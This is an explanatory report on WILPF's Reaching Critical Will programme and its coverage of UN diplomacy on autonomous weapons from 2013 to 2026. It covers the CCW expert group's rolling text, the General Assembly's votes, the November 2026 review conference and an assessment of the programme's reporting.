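# Reaching Critical Will: WILPF's monitoring of autonomous weapons talks

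## The programme, its people and the talks it follows

Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament programme run by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist anti-war organisation with its secretariat in Geneva. Its staff attend United Nations talks on weapons, where they lobby for disarmament and report on what governments say. They also keep an archive of the documents. Since 2013 they have covered the diplomacy on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. WILPF wants a treaty that bans such weapons, so the programme has a position in the talks it reports on.

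WILPF, the parent organisation, is much older. Feminist activists founded it in The Hague in 1915, during the First World War, and adopted a resolution for universal disarmament there. According to LSE's *A century of feminist peace activism*, a petition that WILPF launched in 1930 had 8 million signatures by the time the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932. By the mid-1930s the conference had nearly collapsed.

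Felicity Ruby founded Reaching Critical Will in 1999 to open up the UN's work on nuclear disarmament. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), Acheson, the programme's director, said that campaigners had attended meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only irregularly, and that outsiders had trouble finding out what had happened or why it mattered. The programme would help activists get into the meetings and tell everyone else what happened there. WILPF, in *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation*, dates its coverage of the nuclear treaty to 2000 and of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to 2002. Reaching Critical Will's *Research and advocacy projects* shows that the programme also took on other subjects, including missile defence and space weapons, which the staff investigated in 2007, armed drones, the arms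 trade and the bombing of towns.

### Taking up autonomous weapons

The programme took up autonomous weapons through a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations formed the campaign in October 2012, and WILPF joined that December, as WILPF US's *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* records. Reaching Critical Will calls WILPF a founding member, which seems fair since it joined four months before the public launch in London. In May 2013 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions called for a moratorium on the weapons at the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and WILPF held an event alongside the session. Beatrice Fihn, then the programme's manager, was its contact for the campaign. Governments had not yet agreed to hold their own talks on the subject.

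*Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, by Reaching Critical Will's staff, gives several reasons for singling out these weapons even though WILPF opposes all war. Most are predictions that the weapons would kill more civilians, set off an arms race, make wars easier to start, and be unable to comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). One reason is moral and does not depend on these predictions. It holds that a human being must answer for taking a life, and that handing the job to a machine is "especially cynically abhorrent". The paper also distinguishes these weapons from remotely piloted drones, where a person still picks the target and decides when to fire.

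### Three people and their money

The programme had three staff in early 2023, by Acheson's count, down from a peak of four, in an organisation of about thirty. WILPF's current page also lists three people, with Acheson as director, Emma Bjertén as manager and Laura Varella as programme associate. Bjertén previously worked on small arms and did research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Varella is a lawyer who worked with human rights organisations in Brazil and first came to the programme as a consultant on explosive weapons. Both monitor the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Staff*. Acheson told the interviewer that when hiring, they look for people who can write a lot on very tight deadlines, sometimes daily during a conference. The three also follow several nuclear and arms trade treaties, so autonomous weapons get only part of their time.

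Acheson (who uses the pronoun "they") has been there for most of the programme's life. As a student from Toronto they interned with Randall Forsberg, who had written the call for the Nuclear Freeze, the American mass movement of the 1980s. They joined Reaching Critical Will in New York as an intern in 2005 and were running it by 2007. From 2008 to 2024 they also represented WILPF on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Their main writing:

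- *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy*, a book on the campaign for the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons.
- *Abolishing State Violence: A World Beyond Bombs, Borders, and Cages*, a book that joins disarmament to the movements against prisons and border enforcement. Acheson was an anti-prison activist before they worked on weapons.
- "To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots", an article in *The Nation* from October 2018.
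- *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* and *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence*, two papers from 2020 that WILPF still cited in its later submission to the UN on military AI.
- A WILPF article of April 2020 on the risks of relying on technology to deal with Covid-19.

Less information is available about the programme's funding. Acheson said in 2023 that it took no money from nuclear-armed states. Some other governments paid for the reporting, the archive and the website, foundations funded particular projects, and individuals made small donations. The one government partner on record is Switzerland, which worked with the programme on reports from 2011 to 2015 about how states were carrying out a nuclear disarmament plan. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Who we are*, WILPF's UN office in New York is the programme's fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that can receive funds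 on its behalf.

Acheson criticised think tanks that take money from the nuclear weapon industry. The interviewer later asked how a European NATO government's donation to the programme differed from the same government paying a think tank to work on test ban verification. Acheson answered that the programme's donors paid for its general work and had no say over the content, whereas a project grant can come with a political goal. They added that the staff had been extremely critical of some of the programme's funders. The distinction is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily test it. Acheson named no donors in the interview, and WILPF (2024) printed no figures in its annual report for 2023, instead referring readers to an online donor list and offering audited accounts on request.

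### The seat in Stop Killer Robots

For roughly a decade, Reaching Critical Will also helped run the coalition it had joined. Its staff represented WILPF on the leadership body from the campaign's first year, and in an October membership list the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) still named the programme's team as leading WILPF's part. The steering committee handles membership, grants, finance and staff, and gives guidance on policy and strategy. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) and *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the latter of which runs to March 2024, both list WILPF among the committee's nine organisations.

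The programme no longer holds the seat it had on the coalition's committee from 2013 to 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) announced a change of governance and listed nine organisations on the committee. WILPF and the Association for Aid Relief, Japan, were not among them, and a Nigerian youth foundation and a disarmament group based in Egypt and France had joined. The committee has since grown to twelve, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* does not list WILPF as a member. The programme's website is unclear on this. An older page still lists it on the committee, while a newer one says only that staff "have been" members.

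The coalition gave no reason in its report. Acheson's time on the ICAN steering group ended the same year, so it seems more likely that WILPF was stepping back from coalition boards than that it had quarrelled over autonomous weapons, but this is a guess. WILPF still lists Stop Killer Robots among the networks it works with.

The programme contributed to the campaign mainly by delivering WILPF's statements in Geneva from May 2014 onwards, lobbying delegations, and reporting on the meetings. In March 2019 WILPF also published a *Guide to Killer Robots* for members and other activists who wanted an introduction to the issue and the diplomacy. The work continued after the seat ended. WILPF (2025) reported campaigning for a treaty at conferences in Sierra Leone, Vienna, Geneva and New York during 2024. In April 2025 the programme sent the UN Secretary-General its analysis of military AI, according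 to WILPF's *Stories of Feminist Peace 2025*.

So for years, the people writing up the talks were also helping to steer the main lobby in them. Acheson has been open about this, saying in the 2023 interview that "we're not an unbiased neutral party" and that all of the programme's analysis "is also advocacy". It makes sense to read the reports as a participant's notes, which are a better guide to who said what than to who had the stronger case.

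### Two forums with different rules

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including those that are building the weapons under discussion.

CCW states decided in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the full calendar). Any state party can take part, and international and non-governmental organisations can attend as observers. The group only makes recommendations. The annual meeting of the states parties and the review conference, held about every five years, make the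 decisions. Like the group, both work by consensus.

The group's record shows the effect of the rule. By 2018 delegations had four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or no new legal measures. Three years later, much the same options remained. The group met for three sessions in 2021 and could not reach consensus even on how to reflect its deliberations in a report.

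The annual meeting of 2023 gave the group its latest mandate, which runs from 2024 to the review conference in November 2026. Under it, the group is to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are building blocks, short of a treaty text, and an "instrument" may or may not bind the states that join it. This wording was a compromise that governments accepted whether or not they wanted a treaty. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, has worked from a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that he revises as the talks go on. In 2024 and 2025 the group held two five-day meetings a year.

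Observers can stay in the room only if the states let them. At the annual CCW meeting of November 2022, non-governmental organisations had to leave before the states adopted that year's report on autonomous weapons, which Stop Killer Robots complained about in *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*. Such exclusion is a serious problem for a programme founded on the idea of transparency.

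The other forum is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member belongs to it. It meets each October and November and can adopt resolutions by majority vote, whereas under the CCW's rule a single objection can block a decision. The full Assembly votes again on the resolutions the committee adopts, usually in December. In 2023 the committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

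The procedure is easier, but a resolution of this kind does not bind anyone. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, set up talks or open negotiations on a treaty. Acheson's staff have watched the General Assembly open such negotiations. Despite resistance from nuclear-armed states, it launched the talks that produced the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. That precedent is one reason some campaigners turn to the General Assembly in New York when the talks in Geneva stall.

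### What the programme publishes

Each forum has its own bulletin. The *CCW Report* covers the expert group and the convention's other meetings. Around 2020 the programme was producing a report on each day of the talks, so that people outside the room could follow the arguments while the session was still running. The *First Committee Monitor* covers the General Assembly committee's autumn session and every weapon on its agenda, so autonomous weapons share the space with nuclear arms, small arms and others. The *AWS Diplomacy Report* covers diplomacy on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) outside the CCW.

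Acheson described the intended readers as activists, students and researchers, and also government officials who are new to a subject or whose missions cannot staff every meeting. A delegation with one diplomat covering all of disarmament may well learn about a session it missed from a campaigner's account.

The archive of statements, working papers and voting records is probably the least partisan thing the programme makes. Acheson said that many officials use it because the UN's own website is less complete and harder to search, and that departing diplomats send their successors there to find their country's past positions, which the office no longer has on file. Acheson presented this as the kind of story they had heard, so it should be treated with some caution. Stop Killer Robots provides a small piece of independent support. Its annual report, published after WILPF had lost its seat,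 linked to Reaching Critical Will's copy of the voting record when reporting the General Assembly's December 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

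## Reporting the Geneva expert talks, 2024 to 2026

Reaching Critical Will covers the expert group in its *CCW Report*. The report came out daily in earlier years, but by 2025 there was about one edition per session, plus a preview beforehand and notes on some of the consultations between sessions. Laura Varella or Ray Acheson signs the main article.

Varella's *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* (2025), the preview of the March 2025 session, combines briefing with lobbying. Varella recapped the two sessions of 2024 and complained that the group had spent too much time rewording existing law and too little on prohibitions. She then discussed developments outside the talks, including Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza and a billion-dollar weapons factory that the American start-up Anduril was building. She ended with six recommendations to states, starting with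 a call for treaty negotiations.

Session reports appear within about five days of a session's end. In them, Varella names and quotes governments and gives her opinion of their arguments. The notes on informal consultations are drier. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) covers an online meeting for observers in January 2026, going through the chair's changes to the draft one by one and then the objections. It identifies only the chair, so readers learn that "a few" participants disliked a word but not who they were.

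The programme can't report on what is said in closed meetings. Varella (2026) recorded in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the chair held informal consultations without civil society on the Tuesday and Thursday evenings of the March 2026 session. On the Wednesday night he circulated revised versions of three parts of the draft. Her readers could see that the text had changed, but not what governments had offered each other on the Tuesday evening. The programme also couldn't report on consultations between sessions. In the months before March 2025 the chair held three with the states parties and one with observers.

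### The draft and its five boxes

The chair first put forward the rolling text at the second session of 2024. It has five parts, which delegates call boxes:

- Box I describes which weapons the text is about.
- Box II restates existing international humanitarian law.
- Box III contains obligations specific to autonomous weapons, including prohibitions.
- Box IV covers legal reviews, testing, training and other ways to reduce risk, such as guarding against bias.
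- Box V deals with responsibility and accountability.

The box a duty appears in matters because states already have the duties in Box II, while those in Box III may be new, and several governments don't want new ones. Observers complained in January 2026 that Box IV's wording only recommended legal reviews and testing. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to delete the opening words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures could become obligations.

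Some technical objections concerned a paragraph of Box III that let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair said he had taken it from the cluster munitions treaty. Participants answered that he had left out the treaty's reporting and transparency duties, and that the comparison was weak because that treaty actually bans a set of weapons.

### The wording on human control

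At the start of 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Varella's *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025) reports that most delegations present in March wanted to keep this phrase or something like it, and a minority wanted to delete it. She thought the debate was one of the group's most in-depth in years, because the chair made delegates justify their positions instead of repeating them. She quoted the United States at length on how autonomy might spare civilians, but didn't list the states that wanted to delete the phrase.

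The chair revised the draft several times that year, and the version dated December 2025 moved the phrase on human control from Box II to Box III. He told observers in January that Box II was for existing law and Box III for obligations specific to these weapons. The move also addressed an objection from some delegations, which argued that human control was not part of existing humanitarian law. But it made human control look more like a new rule, which those delegations did not want either.

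In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control depends on whether someone can limit what a weapon does or stop it. Good faith is a state of mind, so a commander could judge carefully and sincerely and still launch a weapon that nobody can call back. Varella reported that many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak to protect civilians, though again she didn't name them. Pakistan objected to the underlying legal argument, saying that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present-day problems, not whether the words already appear in humanitarian law.

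The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of the September session. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey referred on the last day to the text's mentions of "control and human judgment". The chair used the same phrase when he presented the report the following week. Neither used the American wording or the qualifier "context-appropriate". If the report uses this phrase, it keeps the word "control" but now applies "human" to "judgment". That looks like a compromise with a delegation that would not accept "human control", although no one at the talks explained it that way.

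Governments and campaigners interpreted the result differently. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report for affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control was important, and that each state should decide what form it takes. Nearly everyone now accepts some version of the phrase, but they disagree over whether it creates any obligations.

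### Which weapons count

The second long argument, about scope, had two parts. One was over the word "lethal" in the group's title. In March 2025 Russia argued that lethality requires, at a minimum, ending lives. It accepted that the word might also cover harming people's health, but not damaging objects. Singapore wanted to cover only weapons "designed to kill". Israel, South Korea and the United States also favoured narrow readings. Norway replied that this would limit the subject to anti-personnel weapons, although the law of war protects more than people. It credited the point to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law.

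In the other part of the dispute, some delegations held that a weapon should count only if it does three things autonomously: identify, select and engage its targets. The rules would then not cover a weapon that chooses among vehicles a person has already identified and fires by itself. Several states objected that this would exclude many systems the group ought to consider. Switzerland said it would be very sceptical of any result that required all three functions and was also limited to lethal systems. Varella named no other state on either side of this question.

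The December 2025 draft made concessions to both camps. The chair removed the text defining "lethal" and restored "identify". CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes the weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A new sub-paragraph adds that a system still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters. A few observers told the chair in January that this did not fix the problem with "identify".

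By July the description had become paragraph 25 of a draft final report. The ICRC (2026) called it workable and principled, and warned states not to narrow it. On the last day of the September session, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. He said that it concerns what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design, and noted that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria and not adopted them. On his reading, the paragraph excludes a "designed to kill" test.

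He also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. A group that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, is a "specific group of targets". If they instead give the weapon a category and it determines which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. His explanation still included the three verbs, so the broader camp seems to have had more success on "lethal" than on "identify". Turkey called the whole paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

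### From 42 states to a majority

While the wording shifted, the number of governments ready to negotiate on it grew. On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 42 states that said they were ready to start negotiating in the CCW, based on the rolling text. Article 36, a British campaign group, noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the United Kingdom was not among them. The group also correctly predicted that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

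Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), on the annual meeting that November, lists 44 endorsers. The count passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half, among the supporters. After the September session the total was 76, including 70 CCW parties.

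Under a consensus rule, a majority can't override objections. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the US position had hardened over six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, with support from Russia, India and Turkey. The US had also formally approached at least six countries through diplomatic channels to seek support on the draft. One diplomat saw this as a sign that it was trying to reach a consensus.

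On the evening of Friday 4 September the chair proposed to reconvene at half past seven and to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

States deleted parts of the text to reach agreement. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version has no references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrows the legal scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. It keeps the description of the weapons, the requirement of control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, but still considered the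 text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Austria took much the same view at the preparatory meeting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the elements to become the basis for a negotiating mandate and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The report itself, which did not call for a negotiating mandate, recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

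### The review conference of November 2026

Reaching Critical Will had announced that it would monitor the September session, the preparatory meeting and the review conference. This account of those meetings is based on UN transcripts, journalists and other campaigners, and none of the judgements below are Reaching Critical Will's.

The review conference nearly failed because of a dispute over who could speak. Russia had been raising objections about observers for some time. In early 2025 Varella reported that Russia was refusing to confirm the expert group's rules of procedure unless others agreed to restrict non-governmental organisations. She later linked disputes like these to the difficulty of finding a president for the review conference. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate one, and the turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement. A Swiss ambassador eventually took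 the chair.

In the week before the conference, two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported Russia's conditions that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and that the segment stop if any state party complained. The target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the rule would also have restricted civil society. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany objected that one delegation would be taking over the president's powers. The United States, Panama and the United Kingdom also opposed the demand. On Monday, 16 November, the opening day of the review conference, Russia blocked that agenda too, as Arete News reported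 in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

When delegates reached the substance, they considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the week. A clear majority backed it early on, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then by stages an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half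 past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. It will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reported. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs the weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but the objections he describes in the final hours are all Russian. The evidence for American pressure on the text is stronger for September.

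Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted. The mandate has advanced somewhat since 2023, from formulating elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. But the instrument's legal force is still as open as in 2023, and any state can still block it at the end.

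Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office had argued that autumn in the programme's *First Committee Monitor* that consensus in the CCW had turned from an aspiration into a precondition for doing anything, which rewards whoever is willing to withhold agreement.

### Reporting while campaigning

Acheson has said that all of the programme's analysis is also advocacy, but its factual reporting holds up well against other sources. The changes to Box I listed in Acheson's note of January 2026 all appear in the chair's draft, including the added word "functionally", "operator" in place of "user", the return of "identify" and a new sub-paragraph. The session dates that Varella gave in November 2025 match those on the UNODA page for the 2026 talks. Three researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also monitored the September 2025 session. SIPRI's *Convention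 on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* lists the session's main subjects as the characteristics of the weapons and the human element in their use. The programme's note, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), highlighted the same two subjects.

The report on the March 2025 talks is part record and part editorial argument. It records what Russia, Singapore, Norway, Switzerland and the United States said, mostly in direct quotation, and which side had more support in the room. The UN transcript of September 2026 indirectly supports part of this record, since the chair mentioned rejecting the kind of design test that Varella had attributed to Singapore. The longest quotation in the article is from the United States. Varella follows it with four paragraphs of rebuttal, calling the US position "frustrating" and describing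 autonomous weapons as another tool of oppression in a capitalist and racist world. The article includes no American reply. A reader who wanted the best legal case against new rules would do better to read Turkey's statement in the UN transcript.

Her head counts need more care. "It's clear that most states are ready to take the next step", Varella wrote in March 2026, when the tally had just passed 70. Going by the August figures, that is true of a narrow majority of the CCW's parties, but not of most of the UN's 193 members. The campaign's other totals measure different things. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cited its figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Midway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described the 98 as states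 "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government can favour a treaty in principle without accepting this draft as the place to start, so the totals shouldn't be read as a single trend.

The coverage also has omissions and errors. Varella's report on the 31-minute annual meeting of November 2025 does not mention that the United States spoke, although the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* includes it. Her preview of March 2025 assigns two pairs of diplomats to the same two sections of the draft and nobody to the other two sections that needed them. The programme's page for 2026 dates the preparatory meeting to 2025. These problems are not serious, but they are a reason to check details against the documents.

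Other people mostly use the programme for its documents. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) links to the archive's copies of the 42-state statement and the rolling text, and Løvold linked to a 2022 speech in the archive to show how the EU had used its speaking time. For the 2025 session, the archive also has the successive drafts, from November 2024 to the revisions of September 2025, so anyone can trace a phrase such as "human control" from one version to the next. Delegations' written statements are safer to quote than the transcripts the UN now publishes, which are produced by software. In one transcript, LAWS, the abbreviation for the weapons, appears as "loss".

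## UN votes and conferences outside the Geneva talks

States can outvote each other in New York, so much of the programme's record there consists of votes. Its *First Committee Monitor* covers the General Assembly's disarmament committee weekly for about five weeks each autumn. The staff also publish a briefing book before the session. Reaching Critical Will's *Turning the Tide from Genocide at UNGA80* (2025) advertised the book along with an index of references to weapons and war in the Assembly's high-level debate. The first issue of Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2024) came out on 4 October and the fifth on 2 November. Acheson signs the editorials, and outside experts contribute articles on their own subjects, such as Yvette Issar's on consensus.

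The editorials cover much more than the committee's agenda. Acheson (2024), in *The Legal and the Just at the UN General Assembly*, opened that year's coverage with the wars in Gaza, Lebanon, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar. Acheson (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*, discussed AI, cyberspace and outer space together, and reported that most states mainly wanted an end to the wars already being fought with existing weapons. That issue is dated 1 November, five days before the committee voted on autonomous weapons. The programme's tables of votes are more useful for readers interested in a single weapon.

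Reaching Critical Will criticises the committee as a "resolution-generating machine" in which states submit and vote on much the same texts every year.

### The record of one resolution

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* has an entry for each of the session's drafts, including L.41, the text on autonomous weapons. The committee can adopt a draft without a vote unless a state requests one, and the entry first names the United States, Iran and Russia as the states that did. It then lists the delegations that explained their votes or their objections to particular wording. The United Kingdom spoke for a group of states, while Russia, Iran, the United States, Austria, Liberia, Indonesia, China, Israel and India spoke for themselves. The entry ends with the results of the votes in the committee and the full General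 Assembly.

Delegations can also ask for votes on single paragraphs, and states voted separately on eleven paragraphs of L.41. The numbers mean little until one reads them beside the text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These are four of the plenary results, in the order for, against and abstaining:

- International law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons: 147–0–9.
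- The Secretary-General has called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument: 140–3–14.
- CCW parties should work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations": 138–5–14.
- The subject goes back on the Assembly's agenda in 2026: 145–4–8.

The mention of future negotiations drew the most opposition, with only five votes against it. Nobody seems to have asked for a separate vote on the paragraph stressing the role of humans in the use of force. This is surprising because delegates in Geneva argued for so long over human control, although "the role of humans" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept.

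The programme's entry gives vote totals but does not name the countries. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), compiled by the Secretariat, sets out voting by country and shows who cast the five votes. The entry's plenary total, 164–6–7, matches the UN General Assembly's catalogue record. The catalogue also lists Russia as an additional sponsor of the resolution, which is hard to believe because Russia had asked for votes on the text. The listing may be a cataloguing error.

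### Four years of resolutions

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Stop Killer Robots (2023) said the first resolution built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in the First Committee a year earlier. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India and Mali among the five states that voted against the resolution in committee. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023), asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The report came out in August 2024 and drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, by Human Rights Watch's count (2024).

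| Year | Resolution | Main request | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | Two days of open consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | Completion of the elements in the CCW, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
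| 2026 | – | – | 163 in favour | – |

The yes votes don't show a trend. In 2023 the plenary recorded twelve fewer than the committee, but it met three days before Christmas, and 26 members did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. A year later only nine did not vote. It is safer to say that more than 150 states have supported each of these texts and that no more than six have opposed any of the first three.

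The Assembly's requests changed more than its vote totals did. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), states set up consultations open to every UN member, international organisations and civil society. The talks were to last two days, preferably after a session of the expert group, and to proceed "in full complementarity" with the group's work. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described them as a way to advance slow-moving negotiations, a larger aim than the resolution sets out. Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), blamed a few militarised states for the limited scope. Human Rights Watch likewise attributed the absence of treaty talks to opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

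Those explanations are a little odd for a body where no state has a veto. The sponsors must have preferred a large majority for a modest request to a smaller one for a mandate to negotiate, evidently keeping some of the habit of consensus from Geneva.

In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly was more explicit about wanting negotiations but less inclined to hold them itself, and it sent the subject back to the CCW. States noted the Secretary-General's calls to "commence" negotiations on a treaty, where the 2024 text had said "urgently conclude", and added his remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". They dropped a passage on the Assembly's own role and its near-universal membership, and removed international criminal law from the list of applicable law. They also called the rolling text "a significant milestone" and, for the first time, mentioned future negotiations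 in the request to the CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) complained that the resolution provided for no further consultations.

The committee voted again on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, and 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the 163 votes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

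### From Costa Rica to Vienna

Governments also met outside the UN. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called in a communiqué for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Caribbean governments issued a declaration in Port of Spain that September, and the Philippines hosted a meeting on Indo-Pacific perspectives in Manila in December. West African states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024 and also called for a treaty. Late that month, Austria held a larger international conference in Vienna, which closed with a summary by the Austrian chair. A chair's summary is weaker than a regional communiqué because it is the host's account of the discussion and commits no other government.

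Varella (2025), in *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed these conferences mainly as a way around the CCW, where she said a handful of states use consensus as a veto. She wrote that "luckily" the discussion had not stayed in one place, and she criticised none of the meetings. Surprisingly, her list also includes the two summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague and Seoul, and the first plenary meeting of the American-led political declaration on the subject. Those meetings produced voluntary commitments rather than the treaty Varella wants, so listing them with Belén and Freetown makes the movement towards a treaty look larger than it was.

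The General Assembly acknowledged the conferences in its first two resolutions. In 2023 it listed those in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago, though Varella leaves out the Luxembourg conference. In 2024 it listed those in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria. The 2025 resolution mentions none of them.

The regional meetings may have a lasting effect on which governments speak. They give small foreign ministries a position to repeat elsewhere, and two of the hosts, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, were among the most quoted governments in the programme's account of the New York consultations.

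### Two days in New York

The programme covered those consultations, held on 12 and 13 May 2025, in its *AWS Diplomacy Report*. In the preview article, published five days before the meeting, Varella wrote that the Geneva talks were neglecting human rights, international criminal law, proliferation, police use and environmental damage. She gave most space to a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, the Holy See and Mexico had asked the expert group to consider.

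Two days after the consultations closed, Acheson (2025) judged in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* that they had served their purpose. At least 96 states and many civil society groups took part, and governments with no delegation in the expert group had a chance to learn and to speak. According to Acheson, most of them strongly supported a binding instrument.

The new material was largely about human rights, which apply in peacetime as well as in war. Participants discussed police forces and border agencies as likely users of the weapons. The expert group, working under a treaty on the conduct of war, had mostly not discussed such users. Malawi warned that algorithms could set off "wanton killing propelled by hate" against people because of their race, gender or skin colour. Amnesty International argued that remote biometric recognition and predictive analytics,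 on which such weapons may depend, are often inaccurate and biased, and sometimes incompatible with human rights law by design. Privacy International asked where the data came from and whether anyone had consented to its use. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, pointed out that generative AI produces false information and argued that engineers can manage such errors but not eliminate them.

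States and campaigners also suggested duties to include in a treaty, such as helping victims, cleaning up the environment and countering algorithmic bias. The treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons contain similar duties towards victims, so in making these suggestions they were already assuming a treaty of that kind.

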